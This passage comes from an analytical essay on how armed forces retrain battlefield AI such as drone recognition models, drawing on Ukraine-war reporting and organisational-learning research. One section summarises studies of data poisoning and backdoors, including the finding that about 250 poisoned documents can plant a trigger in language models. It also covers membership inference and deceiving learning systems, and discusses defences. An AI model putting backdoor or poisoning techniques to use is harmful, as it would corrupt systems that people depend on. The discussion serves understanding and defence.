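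A force can release new models more often without making any of these stages faster. It could start each update before finishing the previous one and release a new model every week, but each model would still be based on failures from about 60 days earlier. Knowing that an armed force updates its software weekly is therefore not enough to tell how old the lessons in each update are.

A small time saving can still be valuable if the problem is about to change. Suppose an enemy uses a camouflage net for 90 days before replacing it. An update that takes 60 days helps the force for the last 30. If retraining in half a day shortens the update to 55.5 days, the force gets 34.5 useful days, so a 7.5 per cent cut in the cycle gives 15 per cent more useful time. Cutting the update from six months to six days, a reduction on the scale reported for AMMO, could give the force 84 useful days instead of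 none, provided that the six days cover the whole process and the new model works.

### Three institutional barriers

Some of the longest delays happen outside the update loop. In a Hudson Institute report, Clark and colleagues identify three barriers in the American armed forces. They also use an analytical model to argue that faster adaptation can beat superior firepower.

Updates can be slow because the people who fight have little contact with the people who equip them. A sailor may know which object a drone misidentified, while the engineer who could correct the model works for a company on another continent and never speaks to the sailor. Military operations and intelligence are also kept separate, under different legal authorities. A recording that would improve a model may be classified, so engineers can't use it until somebody has reviewed it.

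Budgeting is the remaining barrier. The Pentagon buys equipment to meet requirements that officials have predicted, but nobody can predict two years ahead which net or jammer an enemy will use. According to Clark and colleagues, classification reviews add weeks, moving money adds months and formal programme approvals add years.

In *Outpacing China*, his written testimony to Congress, Beck (2024) similarly warned that the budget process can delay the full integration of a successful prototype by at least two years. He also pointed out that prototypes often depend on short-term research money while larger programmes use procurement money, which leaves firms unsure whether they will be paid to continue.

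AMMO shows both kinds of delay. By the autumn of 2023 the Navy could update a model in about six days, but that exercise came a year after the first agreements with the software firms. The contract worth up to $99.7 million followed two and a half years after the exercise. The Navy kept the project going with smaller awards in the meantime, so not all of that time was lost. Still, a force that starts building such a system during a war may wait a long time for its first quick update.

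Clark and colleagues want the Pentagon to build what they call digital rails, which consist of fast links that carry combat data to engineers, simulators that test changes, and secure channels that deliver those changes within hours. They also recommend several separate update loops that share only a few services. Drone crews face an enemy that changes tactics every few weeks, and a single central process would make the crews wait behind programmes that need an update once a year.

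### A specialist unit for updates

West and colleagues propose a new kind of unit for the Australian armed forces, whose goal would be to change robots and AI between engagements. They write that adaptation during contact with the enemy is "unrealistic with current technology". This rules out online learning in combat for now, but a new model could still be deployed the next morning.

West and colleagues describe one case from Ukraine in which this nearly happened. In mid-2022 Russian forces began using camouflage and decoys that confused the recognition software on small Ukrainian drones. Soldiers sent new images to volunteer engineers working remotely, who retrained the model and delivered a patch within days. They report that the patch restored the drones' ability to find Russian positions, but they give no detection rates from before or after.

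They don't recommend copying the arrangement exactly. If each unit finds its own engineers, nobody checks the quality of the changes, and two units' drones may stop working together. Under current Australian rules, however, a unit usually has to go through the manufacturer or a multi-stage certification process to change its software. The armed forces also have no uniformed specialists whose job is to update AI on deployed robots, and much of the data those robots collect never reaches anyone who could use it to retrain a model.

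The proposed unit would do for robots what electronic-warfare specialists already do for aircraft. AI technicians, robotics engineers and software specialists would deploy with the force, modify its AI models and equipment, and keep in touch with laboratories at home. West and colleagues want the unit to be able to create, check and deliver an update within 24 to 72 hours. It might also release new versions daily, much as armed forces routinely change their encryption keys.

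That schedule would leave no time for the 20-day approval in the invented example. West and colleagues propose that the armed forces instead approve certain limits in advance, such as which types of model a unit may use and what range of settings it may choose. The specialists could then make any change within those limits after testing it in a simulator near the front.

Deciding limits beforehand is a sensible way to handle settings, because an officer can specify how far a crew may lower a drone's reporting level. It works less well for retraining, because a model that has started to report hay wagons as trucks is still the same type of model with the same settings, so it would stay within such limits.

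## What soldiers and commanders learn when the software changes

A drone fleet can get better at finding trucks while the army that owns it learns very little. Crews may not know what changed in the software, and headquarters may never ask why the old version failed. Research on organisations suggests that spreading a lesson very quickly can slow later learning, although most of that research uses simulations or civilian volunteers.

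### A simulation of shared knowledge

The best-known simulation comes from *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), by James March of Stanford University. The paper distinguishes exploration, which means trying new possibilities, from exploitation, which means getting better at what already works. A drone crew that starts searching for wheel tracks instead of vehicle outlines is exploring. Organisations tend to neglect exploration because its rewards are less certain and take longer to arrive.

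The simulated world has 30 features, each set at random to 1 or −1. Fifty people start with a random belief about each feature, which can be 1, −1 or 0 for no opinion. The organisation also has a shared code, like a doctrine manual, which starts at 0 for every feature.

In each period, a person who disagrees with one of the code's opinions adopts it with probability p₁. The code learns only from people who are right about more features than it is. If most of them disagree with the code about a feature, the chance that the code changes is

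1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ

where p₂ is the code's learning rate and k is the number of these people who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. With p₂ at 0.5 and k at 3, the chance is 87.5 per cent. Nobody in the simulation observes the world directly, so knowledge improves only when the code copies well-informed people and everyone else copies the code.

March ran each version of the simulation 80 times and found that the organisation ended up knowing more when people learned slowly from the code, and most when the code also learned quickly from them. If p₁, the chance that a person adopts the code's belief in a given period, is 0.9, only 1 per cent of the beliefs that contradict a fixed code survive two periods. If p₁ is 0.1, 81 per cent survive. Some of those beliefs are correct, and the code can learn from them only while somebody still holds them. Eventually everyone agrees with the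 code, including its mistakes, and learning stops.

In groups that mixed fast and slow learners, the slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge but the fast learners benefited most from it, so individuals have little reason to learn slowly. Newcomers also helped because, although they knew less on average than the people they replaced, what they knew was less likely to be in the code already. When each feature of the world had a 2 per cent chance of flipping in every period, an organisation without newcomers eventually did no better than chance. Replacing about a tenth of its members each period prevented this.

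### The same update for every drone

Releasing an update to a whole fleet at once is like setting p₁ to 1. If one brigade had adjusted its own model to look for wheel tracks, the central release would overwrite that model, perhaps before the engineers learned that the adjustment worked.

Identical software also makes a second opinion less useful. If two drones carry different models that each miss 10 per cent of trucks, and their errors are independent, both will miss a given truck only 1 per cent of the time. With identical models and similar views of the truck, that figure could be close to 10 per cent. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that shared models can produce correlated errors.

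A newer simulation suggests that organisations can share lessons without all becoming alike. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) modelled 100 firms that each made 48 linked yes-or-no decisions. A measure of the differences between firms fell by 0.140 when they copied the best performer they could see, but by only 0.060 when they chose from a shared list of practices after checking which would suit them. Forcing every firm to adopt the most popular practice reduced performance. An army could similarly offer its brigades two approved models and let each brigade test them on its own terrain, though it would then have to support more versions.

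Halfway through the simulation, the researchers also changed which decisions worked. Even when they changed everything, fewer than one in twelve of the listed practices lost support, although the list had become a worse guide to what would work. Likewise, the number of drones that carry a model is weak evidence that the model still works.

The comparison between March's simulation and a drone fleet has limits. The people in the simulation never observe the world, whereas a drone can fail to detect a real truck hidden under netting. If somebody records the miss, engineers can learn from it even when every drone carries the same model. Engineers can also train experimental models without sending them to the front, and crews may use identical drones in very different ways.

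A second model in March's paper supports the uniform fleet. When many organisations compete for first place, one with unusually variable results can win despite a lower average, but against a single rival a higher average always improves the odds. A war between two armies looks more like the second case, so a force may be right to give every unit its best software. However, March's model assumes that each side's results are independent, which is unlikely if the enemy can look for a weakness that all the drones share.

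### Learning the wrong lesson from success

Crews and commanders can also misunderstand why their results changed. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, define superstitious learning as feeling strongly that one has learned from experience while being wrong about how actions and results are connected. It often happens when the result would have been much the same whatever the organisation did. An organisation that is doing well credits whatever routine it happens to follow, while one that is doing badly keeps replacing its routines because none of them work.

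When an update reaches every unit at once, it is easy to credit the software with gains that had other causes. Suppose the fleet's hit rate rises from 50 to 65 per cent in the week after a release. The enemy may have moved its jammers to another front that week, but headquarters has no units on the old software for comparison. If half the brigades had kept the old version and their hit rate had risen to 63 per cent, the update would probably account for about two points of the gain instead of 15. Staged release can help catch faults, and it also allows this comparison if the two groups of brigades face similar conditions.

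Levitt and March warn that frequent small changes make matters worse, because the organisation changes again before it has understood the last one. It can then drift at random while its members believe they are improving. Pooling reports from ten brigades helps little if all of them had the same lull in jamming.

*Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, a study of American bank mergers, provides some evidence of superstitious learning outside simulations. Managers who thought their earlier acquisitions had gone well tended to do worse with the next one. The effect was weaker when a bank had more varied experience and had systematically written down what it learned. Drone strikes are much more frequent than mergers and their results are usually easier to judge, so a drone force has a better chance of correcting its mistakes.

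### When a better model makes a worse team

A crew gradually learns when it can rely on its software. It might find that the model misses trucks under nets but almost never mistakes a hay wagon for a truck. The crew would then search woodland by eye and trust any alert over farmland. If an updated model detects the netted trucks but starts mistaking hay wagons for trucks, those habits become dangerous.

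Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied this problem with online workers. In each of 150 rounds, an AI called Marvin judged whether an object was defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead ask for an answer guaranteed to be correct, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning which objects, such as blue squares, Marvin got wrong.

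After 75 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. Teams did better when the update introduced no new errors. When it introduced some, they did worse than teams whose Marvin had never changed, because the workers had to learn a new pattern of mistakes.

The payments show how this can happen. In an invented batch of 100 objects, a worker who knows Marvin's 20 weak spots accepts the other 80 answers and earns $3.20. The updated Marvin makes only 15 mistakes, but ten of them are among the 80 objects that the worker has learned to trust. The worker now gets 70 right and ten wrong, and earns

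70 × $0.04 − 10 × $0.16 = $1.20

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update fits users' experience with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Researchers trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved every model, but the new versions kept only 40 to 76 per cent of the old versions' correct answers. Penalising errors that the old version had not made preserved more of those answers. As the penalty rose, accuracy at first fell only slightly.

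The drone model in the earlier hypothetical regression test would also score badly for compatibility on hay wagons. The old version got 48 of them right and the new one only 30, so the score could be at most 62.5 per cent.

The Marvin experiment exaggerates the danger in one respect. The researchers designed the game so that workers could never learn to judge the objects themselves, whereas a drone operator may recognise a hay wagon on the screen and ignore the alert. But an operator watching several drones may not look closely if earlier alerts have always been right.

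Accuracy matters most in the cases that people don't check. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) shows that a less accurate model can produce a better team if users can safely accept more of its answers without checking them. For a drone crew, a model that is dependable over farmland and poor over woodland may be more useful than one with higher average accuracy whose mistakes are scattered across both.

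### Showing crews what changed

People often assume that an update is an improvement. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether demonstrations could help 280 people judge updates more carefully. Participants corrected a simple game-playing agent that collected coloured balls and tried to avoid lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the program proposed a new version. The researchers told participants that updates could make the agent worse.

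One group watched the old and new versions of the agent play on the board where they had just made their corrections. When the update was worse overall, they made the right choice only 42.0 per cent of the time. Another group watched both versions on a board chosen to maximise the difference in their scores, and chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time. Yet the first group rated its demonstrations higher for showing how the corrections had changed the agent.

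An army could easily repeat the first group's experience by introducing an update with a video of the netted truck the drone can now find. Crews would learn more if they also saw the hay wagons it now misidentifies. Solomon's team could choose revealing boards because they knew the true scores, but an army knows only the errors its tests have found. It could still look for images on which the old and new versions disagree and ask experienced crews to judge them.

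Teams may also learn less when they believe a teammate is an AI. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), all-human teams gained more from experience than teams with a supposed AI member, which a human expert actually controlled. The experiment did not involve software updates.

Public evidence from the military is even thinner. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that a US Army brigade under Colonel Ryan Bell gave each staff section its own chatbot, based on language models trained on military doctrine. The brigade drew lessons from an exercise in Louisiana that April. The staff found several uses for the chatbots but did not let them devise courses of action. Bell said language models don't really understand three-dimensional space.

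The brigade had learned where to trust its tools, but an update can make that knowledge obsolete. If a newer model were much better at planning, staff who kept to the old rule would miss the benefit. The new model might also be worse at a task they had stopped checking. The brigade would have to repeat at least part of its trial after each major update.

### What the weights leave out

Levitt and March observe that members of an organisation learn "the lessons, but not the history" from its routines. A recruit can follow a rule without knowing which failure led to it. Soldiers learn even less from a retrained model, because nobody can read the lesson in its weights.

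Someone who knew why the brigade's old model missed trucks under camouflage nets could use that knowledge for much more than drones. Artillery observers could start looking for wheel tracks, and the brigade's own drivers could cover theirs, but retraining the model helps neither group.

An update can also hide the need for a change in tactics. If drones miss trucks mainly because they fly too high, an update trained on more images might raise the detection rate a little, but flying lower would raise it much more. A commander who sees the rate improving may not ask for a trial at a different height.

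Crews may also lose skills. Those who used to search for tracks by eye may stop once the software does it for them, and new crews may never learn. Levitt and March note that organisations have difficulty recovering knowledge they no longer use. The brigade would need crews who can search by eye if it had to fly drones without recognition software or go back to an older model. It is not known how quickly crews would lose the skill, but occasional practice without the software would show how much they still remember.

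One remedy is to write down the lesson separately. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a team that turned the results of an AI system for pumps into explicit rules. Service technicians came to understand data analysis better, and the analysts learned more about the pumps. A force could similarly attach a short note to every update, giving the suspected cause of the old failure, any known new weaknesses and what crews should do differently.

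Engineers have to infer the cause of a failure from the model's behaviour, so their explanation may be wrong. Trials with a captured net, as in Hoffman's "investigate" step, could test it before it goes into a manual. The trials would take longer than retraining, but the force could release the model first and change the manual later. It might then leave the trials unfinished once the drones are finding trucks again.

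### AI as an aid to human learning

AI can also help people learn, for example by sorting more reports than any headquarters could read. *Adaptation War*, which Mick Ryan wrote for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research organisation, recommends "tailored analytical AI" to connect separate learning processes and speed up analysis. If five brigades each filed two reports of a missed truck, each might see no pattern. Software that grouped reports by meaning could show an analyst that all ten reports mentioned cloth and wheel tracks.

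Ryan wants such tools to get the right lessons to the right people without treating every new observation as a profound change in warfare. He warns that soldiers may not trust the tools enough to use them, and that corrupted data could produce bad advice. He also cites critics who say Israel's military intelligence ignored analysts who warned of the October 2023 Hamas attack because its algorithms had not produced the same warning. Software can't learn from failures that nobody reports, which is a particular problem in the Russian army, where commanders who seem to have failed often lose their jobs.

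The US Army is already building AI tools for finding and sharing lessons. *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes a platform that should help soldiers find lessons now scattered across separate databases. Another tool, Quick-Fire, can generate summaries and after-action reports, according to the U.S. Army's *Transforming Lessons Learned*. Task & Purpose reports that the Army's doctrine writers use AI to analyse reports and exercise data. They aim to deliver doctrine faster, according to Stenson's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (2026). These accounts don't show that units fight differently because of the tools.

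Ben Connable, a retired Marine intelligence officer, doubts that more data will help by itself. He told Army Times in 2026 that collecting information is no longer the main difficulty, and that the more the military digitises, "the worse we're actually doing at synthesizing it for knowledge". Ryan's proposal partly answers this complaint, because he wants AI to do the synthesis. But soldiers learn from an after-action review partly by arguing about what happened, so a unit may learn very little if software writes the report and nobody has that argument.

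Myers (2026), in *The Army wants its units to use more data*, also reports that many units are not organised to use more data. Speakers from the Army and industry nonetheless thought AI might move intelligence between levels of command more quickly.

Simulations give some support for combining human and machine learning. In *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning*, Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues (2021) found that machine-generated knowledge can help an organisation learn when conditions change quickly, but only with a large investment in setting up the systems and coordinating them with people. In simulations by Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues, organisations performed best when people and AI assistants influenced each other's learning equally. In a drone force, crews could tell engineers what they had noticed about wheel tracks, and software could show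 crews a cluster of misses they had not connected.

It is hard to measure whether any of this makes a force more adaptable. The military scholar Nora Bensahel told Army Times that indicators of readiness, such as equipment and training levels, "can't tell you anything about adaptability". She thinks adaptability depends mainly on leaders who think flexibly and are willing to try things that may fail.

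A count of software updates has the same weakness as the readiness figures. An inspector would learn more by asking a crew what a recent update changed, why the old version failed and what they now do differently.

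## How an enemy responds to a system that learns

Every successful update to a drone's recognition model gives the enemy a reason to change how its equipment looks, so that it no longer matches the model's training data. An enemy that keeps losing trucks under one kind of camouflage net will switch to another. Medical imaging models do not face this response, because tumours do not change shape when a hospital installs better software.

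When an enemy changes its behaviour, new training data can also become misleading. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) report in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* that a Ukrainian officer showed them maps of Russian drone routes before and after his unit set up a jammer. Afterwards, the drones avoided the position. The unit's later records would contain very few drones, and a program trained only on those records might indicate that the area no longer needed a jammer.

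An enemy can also stop producing data. Ukraine briefly had success with American HARM missiles, which home in on radar signals, until Russian crews learned to switch their radars off, according to *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025) by RUSI, a British defence research institute. A receiver can't record a radar that is switched off, so specialists have nothing new to add to the threat library.

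### One cycle in the air war over Ukraine

In late 2024 jamming was working well against Russia's long-range drones. The share of Shaheds and decoys that Ukraine listed as "lost" to electronic warfare rose to 45 per cent over October and November, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. This figure may overstate the effect of jamming, because decoys can come down without being jammed.

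Russia responded by making its drones depend less on signals that Ukraine could jam. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*, reported that Russia was expected that September to fit 20-element antennas, which resist jamming of satellite navigation. Two zones of jamming over Kyiv stop drones that rely on satellite navigation or a radio link, but not autonomous ones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) notes that, at the front, Russia was the first to use first-person-view drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which have no radio link to jam.

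Ukraine turned to interceptor drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptors flew nearly 55 per cent more sorties in March 2026 than in February, and had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. Russia then switched to faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July.

Early that summer, Ukraine intercepted only 50 to 60 per cent of the jets. The reported rate was little better on 6 October, when *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that nearly half were getting past the defences. Three weeks later, some units claimed to be intercepting about 80 per cent, according to *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (Euronews, 2026). By December the General Staff was reporting 77.4 per cent, according to *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*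 (Muchitsch, 2026). If Russia launched 1,500 jets in a month, 600 to 750 would get through at the early summer rates and about 340 at the December rate.

Russia responded about three months after Ukraine began using interceptors on a large scale, and Ukraine needed roughly another five months to recover. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) puts the usual Russian delay at three to six months. These intervals are rough because outsiders notice a change when it becomes common, and both sides start work much earlier. Ukraine, for example, had already tried interceptors in combat in 2025.

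Most of this cycle involved new hardware and tactics, and there is no sign in these accounts that retraining decided it. Retraining can help an interceptor's camera recognise a jet drone, but it can't make a slow interceptor fast enough to catch one. The software part of a response may take days while the rest takes months. For example, Ukraine's Zvook system, which listens for drones, can learn the sound of a new type from a week of data, according to *Engines of war*.

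Meanwhile, Russia had already fitted some Shaheds with jammers to disrupt the interceptors, with mixed early results, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*. Ryan adds in *The Adaptation Battle Intensifies* that Russian drones at the front began flying higher, had paint that made them harder to spot, and turned sharply when they detected an interceptor. The Russians had learned about the interceptors partly from videos on social media.

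### Guided weapons that lost their accuracy

The American Excalibur artillery shell steers by GPS. According to confidential Ukrainian assessments, more than half the Excalibur shells that Ukraine fired early in 2023 hit their targets, but within months Russian jamming had cut the rate to below 10 per cent. The exact rate is uncertain because, according to the same assessments, crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and did not observe where many of them landed. The Washington Post described the assessments in May 2024, in an article carried by the Sun Journal.

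No fix for the shell reached Ukraine in that period. A Ukrainian official said Kyiv had reported the problem to Washington but received no answer. An American official denied that bureaucracy had slowed the response and said solutions sometimes arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples. Washington stopped sending the shells. Two artillery commanders said Ukraine had stopped using the affected weapons, according to a New York Times article in The Japan Times (2024).

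The JDAM, a guided bomb dropped from aircraft, surprised Russia in February 2023, but its success rate fell within weeks, and bombs missed by between 65 feet and about three-quarters of a mile. In May, the manufacturers delivered guidance that was more resistant to jamming. Russia stepped up its jamming over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. Even so, the rate was above 60 per cent for much of the year, so the bomb remained useful.

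A third weapon, the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb, took longer to fix. Its air-dropped version hit nearly 90 per cent of the time, but the ground-launched one flies almost twice as far, so losing GPS does more harm, as TWZ's *Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb Headed To Ukraine* explains. In early 2025, after the weapon had gone unused for months, the Americans reinforced connections inside it and test-fired 19, according to Ukrinform's *U.S. to resume shipments of long-range bombs to Ukraine*. Even if all 19 had hit, the true failure rate could have been as high as 15 per cent, and Russian jammers might have behaved differently from those on a test range.

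A force can sometimes restore a weapon's hit rate without changing the weapon. RUSI reports that American GMLRS guided rockets hit their targets close to 70 per cent of the time in 2022, around 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8 per cent in 2025, as Russian air defence units learned to track and shoot them down. Ukraine could raise the rate again by combining the rockets with good intelligence, jamming and other weapons, but this slowed the pace of its strikes and left many targets that it could not strike.

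None of these weapons learned from data. A retrained model faces the same difficulty, with some additional ones.

### A model fitted to the last battle

A model can match the enemy's old habits so well that it fails when they change. In the three-weight truck example, replaying hay wagon examples gave the model perfect scores but left it relying entirely on wheel tracks. If the enemy starts hiding its tracks, the model gives a netted truck a score of zero.

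The version trained only on netted trucks would still score that truck at 55 per cent, because it also responds to cloth. It would keep mistaking hay wagons for trucks, so it isn't a better model overall. But the model that scored perfectly on last month's images fails completely this month. Stored test images would not reveal the problem, because the trucks in them all left tracks.

### An enemy who wants the model to learn

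An enemy who knows somebody is studying their behaviour can act in a certain way for a while just to create an expectation. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyses this tactic against opponents who respond only to how often they have seen each action. The paper defines the "deception bonus" as how much more a player gains from the best deceptive plan than from the best fixed mixture of actions.

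In an invented example, a drone force can watch one of two roads each night. Its software picks the road that trucks have used more often so far, or tosses a coin if the two are tied. The enemy sends an empty truck up the northern road every night for ten nights, then a loaded truck up the southern road every night for the next ten. The drones catch nine or ten of the empty trucks and none of the loaded ones. If the enemy had chosen roads at random, the drones would have caught about five of the loaded trucks.

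For the first ten nights, the force's hit rate is between 90 and 100 per cent. Anyone judging the software by these results would think it was working extremely well and might send it to other brigades.

Software that used only the last three nights of data would detect the switch sooner, but the enemy could then reset the software's predictions by sending two empty trucks instead of ten. Finding out what the trucks were carrying would help more.

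Deception can stop working if the observer learns the truth afterwards. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) models an agent that tries to hide its destination from an observer that retrains after each trip. If the agent adapts too slowly, it falls further behind the observer with each trip until the deception fails. In combat, however, the observer may never find out where a convoy was going.

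In other simulations, deception worked. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), an adversary who inferred the agents' importance from their behaviour always found the important one without deception, but picked a decoy once the deception was strong enough. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025) used an aircraft model to show how a defender who understands their own system can steer an attacker's learning towards a weaker attack.

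These results show that deceiving a learning opponent works when the rules are known and the deceiver understands, at least roughly, how the opponent learns. They don't show that anyone has done it in war. Russia launches many cheap decoy drones, but their known purpose is to use up Ukrainian air defences. The decoys might also distort the data Ukraine uses to train its models, whether or not Russia intends it.

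### How much corrupted data it takes

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it learns something false. One version creates a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a particular trigger. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor.

The largest experiment on how much poisoned data such an attack needs used language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, using more text for larger models. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained three models for each of 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, for 72 models in all.

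The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no noticeable protection.

The researchers found much the same when they fine-tuned existing models, which is closer to how a force would update a planning tool. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones were needed. Further training on clean text weakened one backdoor, but slowly and unevenly. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted at the start would survive the full safety training that commercial models receive, and they studied only a few simple kinds of bad behaviour.

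Experiments closer to a drone's recognition model are more reassuring. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) built a set of images of military and civilian vehicles at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They poisoned part of it, using a visible patch as the trigger. The attack could succeed only when they poisoned "a substantial portion" of the data, which made them doubt that it was practical. But their set was small and not very varied, and they tested a modified version of just one attack.

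Physical signals can be even harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) found that many attacks on a detector needed several times more poisoned samples than the original training set contained. Adding that many samples takes a long time, during which normal changes in the machinery could make the poison ineffective and a human operator might notice the attack.

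The difference matters for a collection like Ukraine's 5 million labelled frames. If 250 corrupted frames were enough, an enemy would have to corrupt 0.005 per cent of the collection. If it took 1 per cent, the enemy would have to corrupt 50,000 frames. Nobody has published how many it would take with real combat footage.

Combat differs from the laboratory in ways that help each side. Souly and colleagues controlled everything in their documents, including the response the model was supposed to learn. An enemy in front of a drone's camera controls only what the camera sees, while the force's own annotators choose the frames and write the labels. But the enemy supplies nearly every real target in a force's footage, whereas someone who poisons text on the internet controls only a tiny part of that text. The force may also have only a few hundred frames of a new vehicle, so a small number of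 misleading ones could make up a large share of the model's training data on it.

The language-model result is most relevant to planning tools that train on large amounts of text from many sources, such as news, captured documents and intercepted messages. An enemy would probably need far more than 250 poisoned examples to corrupt a recognition model trained on checked video.

### What captured equipment reveals

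An attack drone carries its model into enemy territory, and some drones land without exploding. *Engines of war* says that Russia might copy captured Ukrainian hardware, but that encryption on the chip would take valuable time to break. If the force updates its model frequently, the version the enemy recovers may be out of date by then.

A recovered model is useful mainly because the enemy can test ideas against it in private. Normally they test a new camouflage net by hanging it over a truck and waiting to see whether a drone attacks. With a copy of the model, they can learn which disguises work against it without losing any trucks, and the force gets no record of the trials.

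Liezenga and colleagues list another kind of attack, membership inference, which tries to establish whether a particular example was in the training data. An enemy could use it to find out which of its vehicles the force has already photographed. An enemy that captured two versions of the system might learn even more by comparing them, since the differences show what the force has recently learned to recognise, and so which disguise to abandon.

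Physically examining a system can reveal its weaknesses, even if it contains no AI. RUSI's researchers took apart Russian interceptor missiles for their study of Russian air defence systems, and they argue that Ukraine can find and exploit more weaknesses as it learns how those systems work.

### When both sides learn

If both sides keep updating, each side's improvements change the data the other collects. In the invented example below, the enemy has two nets, A and B, and the drone force's model can recognise trucks under only one of them at a time. Each side adapts to the previous month's results.

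| Month | Enemy's net | Model trained for | Netted trucks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 70% |
| 2 | B | A | 10% |
| 3 | B | B | 70% |
| 4 | A | B | 10% |
| 5 | A | A | 70% |

Every update raises the detection rate by 60 percentage points. Over a year the force could truthfully report five such gains, but it would still find only 40 per cent of the trucks on average. It would find the same share if the model never changed and the enemy picked a net at random every day. The enemy gains no lasting advantage from new nets either.

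The average depends on how long each side takes to respond. If the force needs d days to retrain after a new net appears, and the enemy needs e days to change nets after that, the average detection rate is

(10d + 70e) ÷ (d + e)

When d and e are equal, this is 40 per cent. If the force needs 10 days and the enemy 30, it rises to 55 per cent. The force benefits for as long as it stays faster, though that may not be enough to win battles.

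The cycle produces no lasting gain because the model forgets one net when it learns the other. Replay could end the cycle by letting one model recognise both nets, and the enemy would then need one the model had never seen. But net A disappears from new footage once the enemy stops using it. If engineers train only on recent frames, the model will lose the ability to recognise net A, which the enemy is waiting to use again.

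Real contests can produce lasting progress. RUSI's *Iskander* notes that defence against short-range ballistic missiles has improved markedly in the 30 years since the Patriot's poor performance in the 1991 Gulf War. But it describes the competition between missiles and defences as having no fixed end point.

It is hard to tell when an enemy has changed something. Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37 per cent in August 2025 to 6 per cent in September, according to Forces News' *Patriot-proof*, and some reports attributed the drop to new software in Russia's Iskander missile. RUSI considered a steeper flight path, better decoys and larger salvos as explanations. It found the flight path and the decoys plausible, but none of the three proven.

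Interception rates for ballistic missiles are also unstable. From June to September 2025 Ukraine intercepted 67 of 179 missiles, but 52 of those interceptions came in six engagements. It intercepted none in 36 of the 50 attacks, though some of those missiles may have been aimed at places without a Patriot. Because the interceptions are so concentrated, a single night can change the monthly rate a lot. Engineers who changed the software after every fall in the rate might be responding to an enemy update that never happened.

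### What protection costs in time

A force can check its data before training on it. Each record can carry a digital signature from the drone that made it, and an analyst can check whether a scout or another sensor saw the same thing. The signature shows that the drone filmed a truck, but not whether the truck was a decoy. The analyst's check is slower. Reviewing 5,000 new frames at 30 seconds each would take one person about 42 hours, or ten people just over four.

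Software can reduce this work. Liezenga and colleagues' detector learns to compress and rebuild ordinary images, then flags any image with parts it rebuilds badly. It needs no access to the recognition model and did better than the existing methods they tried. *TraceGuard* (2026) uses a different principle to filter data before training. A small amount of poison can influence a large model only if the poisoned examples push it in the same direction, so a filter can look for what they have in common.

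A filter that discards everything suspicious could throw away the examples the force most needs, because the first few images of a new enemy vehicle also look unusual and have a lot in common. Somebody would have to look at the suspicious images, which would use up some of the time the filter saved.

Another defence is to wait before using new data. If the force had held its records for two weeks in the convoy example, it might have noticed that the northern trucks were empty. Waiting does less harm when the rest of the loop is fast. If the enemy uses a net for 90 days, a two-week wait cuts the useful life of a 60-day update from 30 days to 16, and that of a six-day update from 84 days to 70. A fast force can therefore wait longer before using its data, provided that it doesn't remove the wait to save time.

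The force can also give its units different models. If it divides its drones equally among three models, and a new net defeats only one of them, the average detection rate falls from 70 to 50 per cent rather than to 10 per cent. An enemy who captures a drone also learns about only one of the three. But if one test team needs eight days per model, testing all three takes 24 days. Three teams would avoid the delay at three times the cost.

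This protection is much weaker if all three models learned from the same misleading footage. Britain's Storm Shadow missile is less vulnerable to jamming than purely GPS-guided weapons because it also uses two other navigation systems, one of which matches the ground below to a stored map. Drones could similarly combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, which might still detect a truck's engine when a net hides its outline. Unlike a new model, though, a thermal camera has to be bought and fitted to every drone.

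## Whether faster adaptation wins battles

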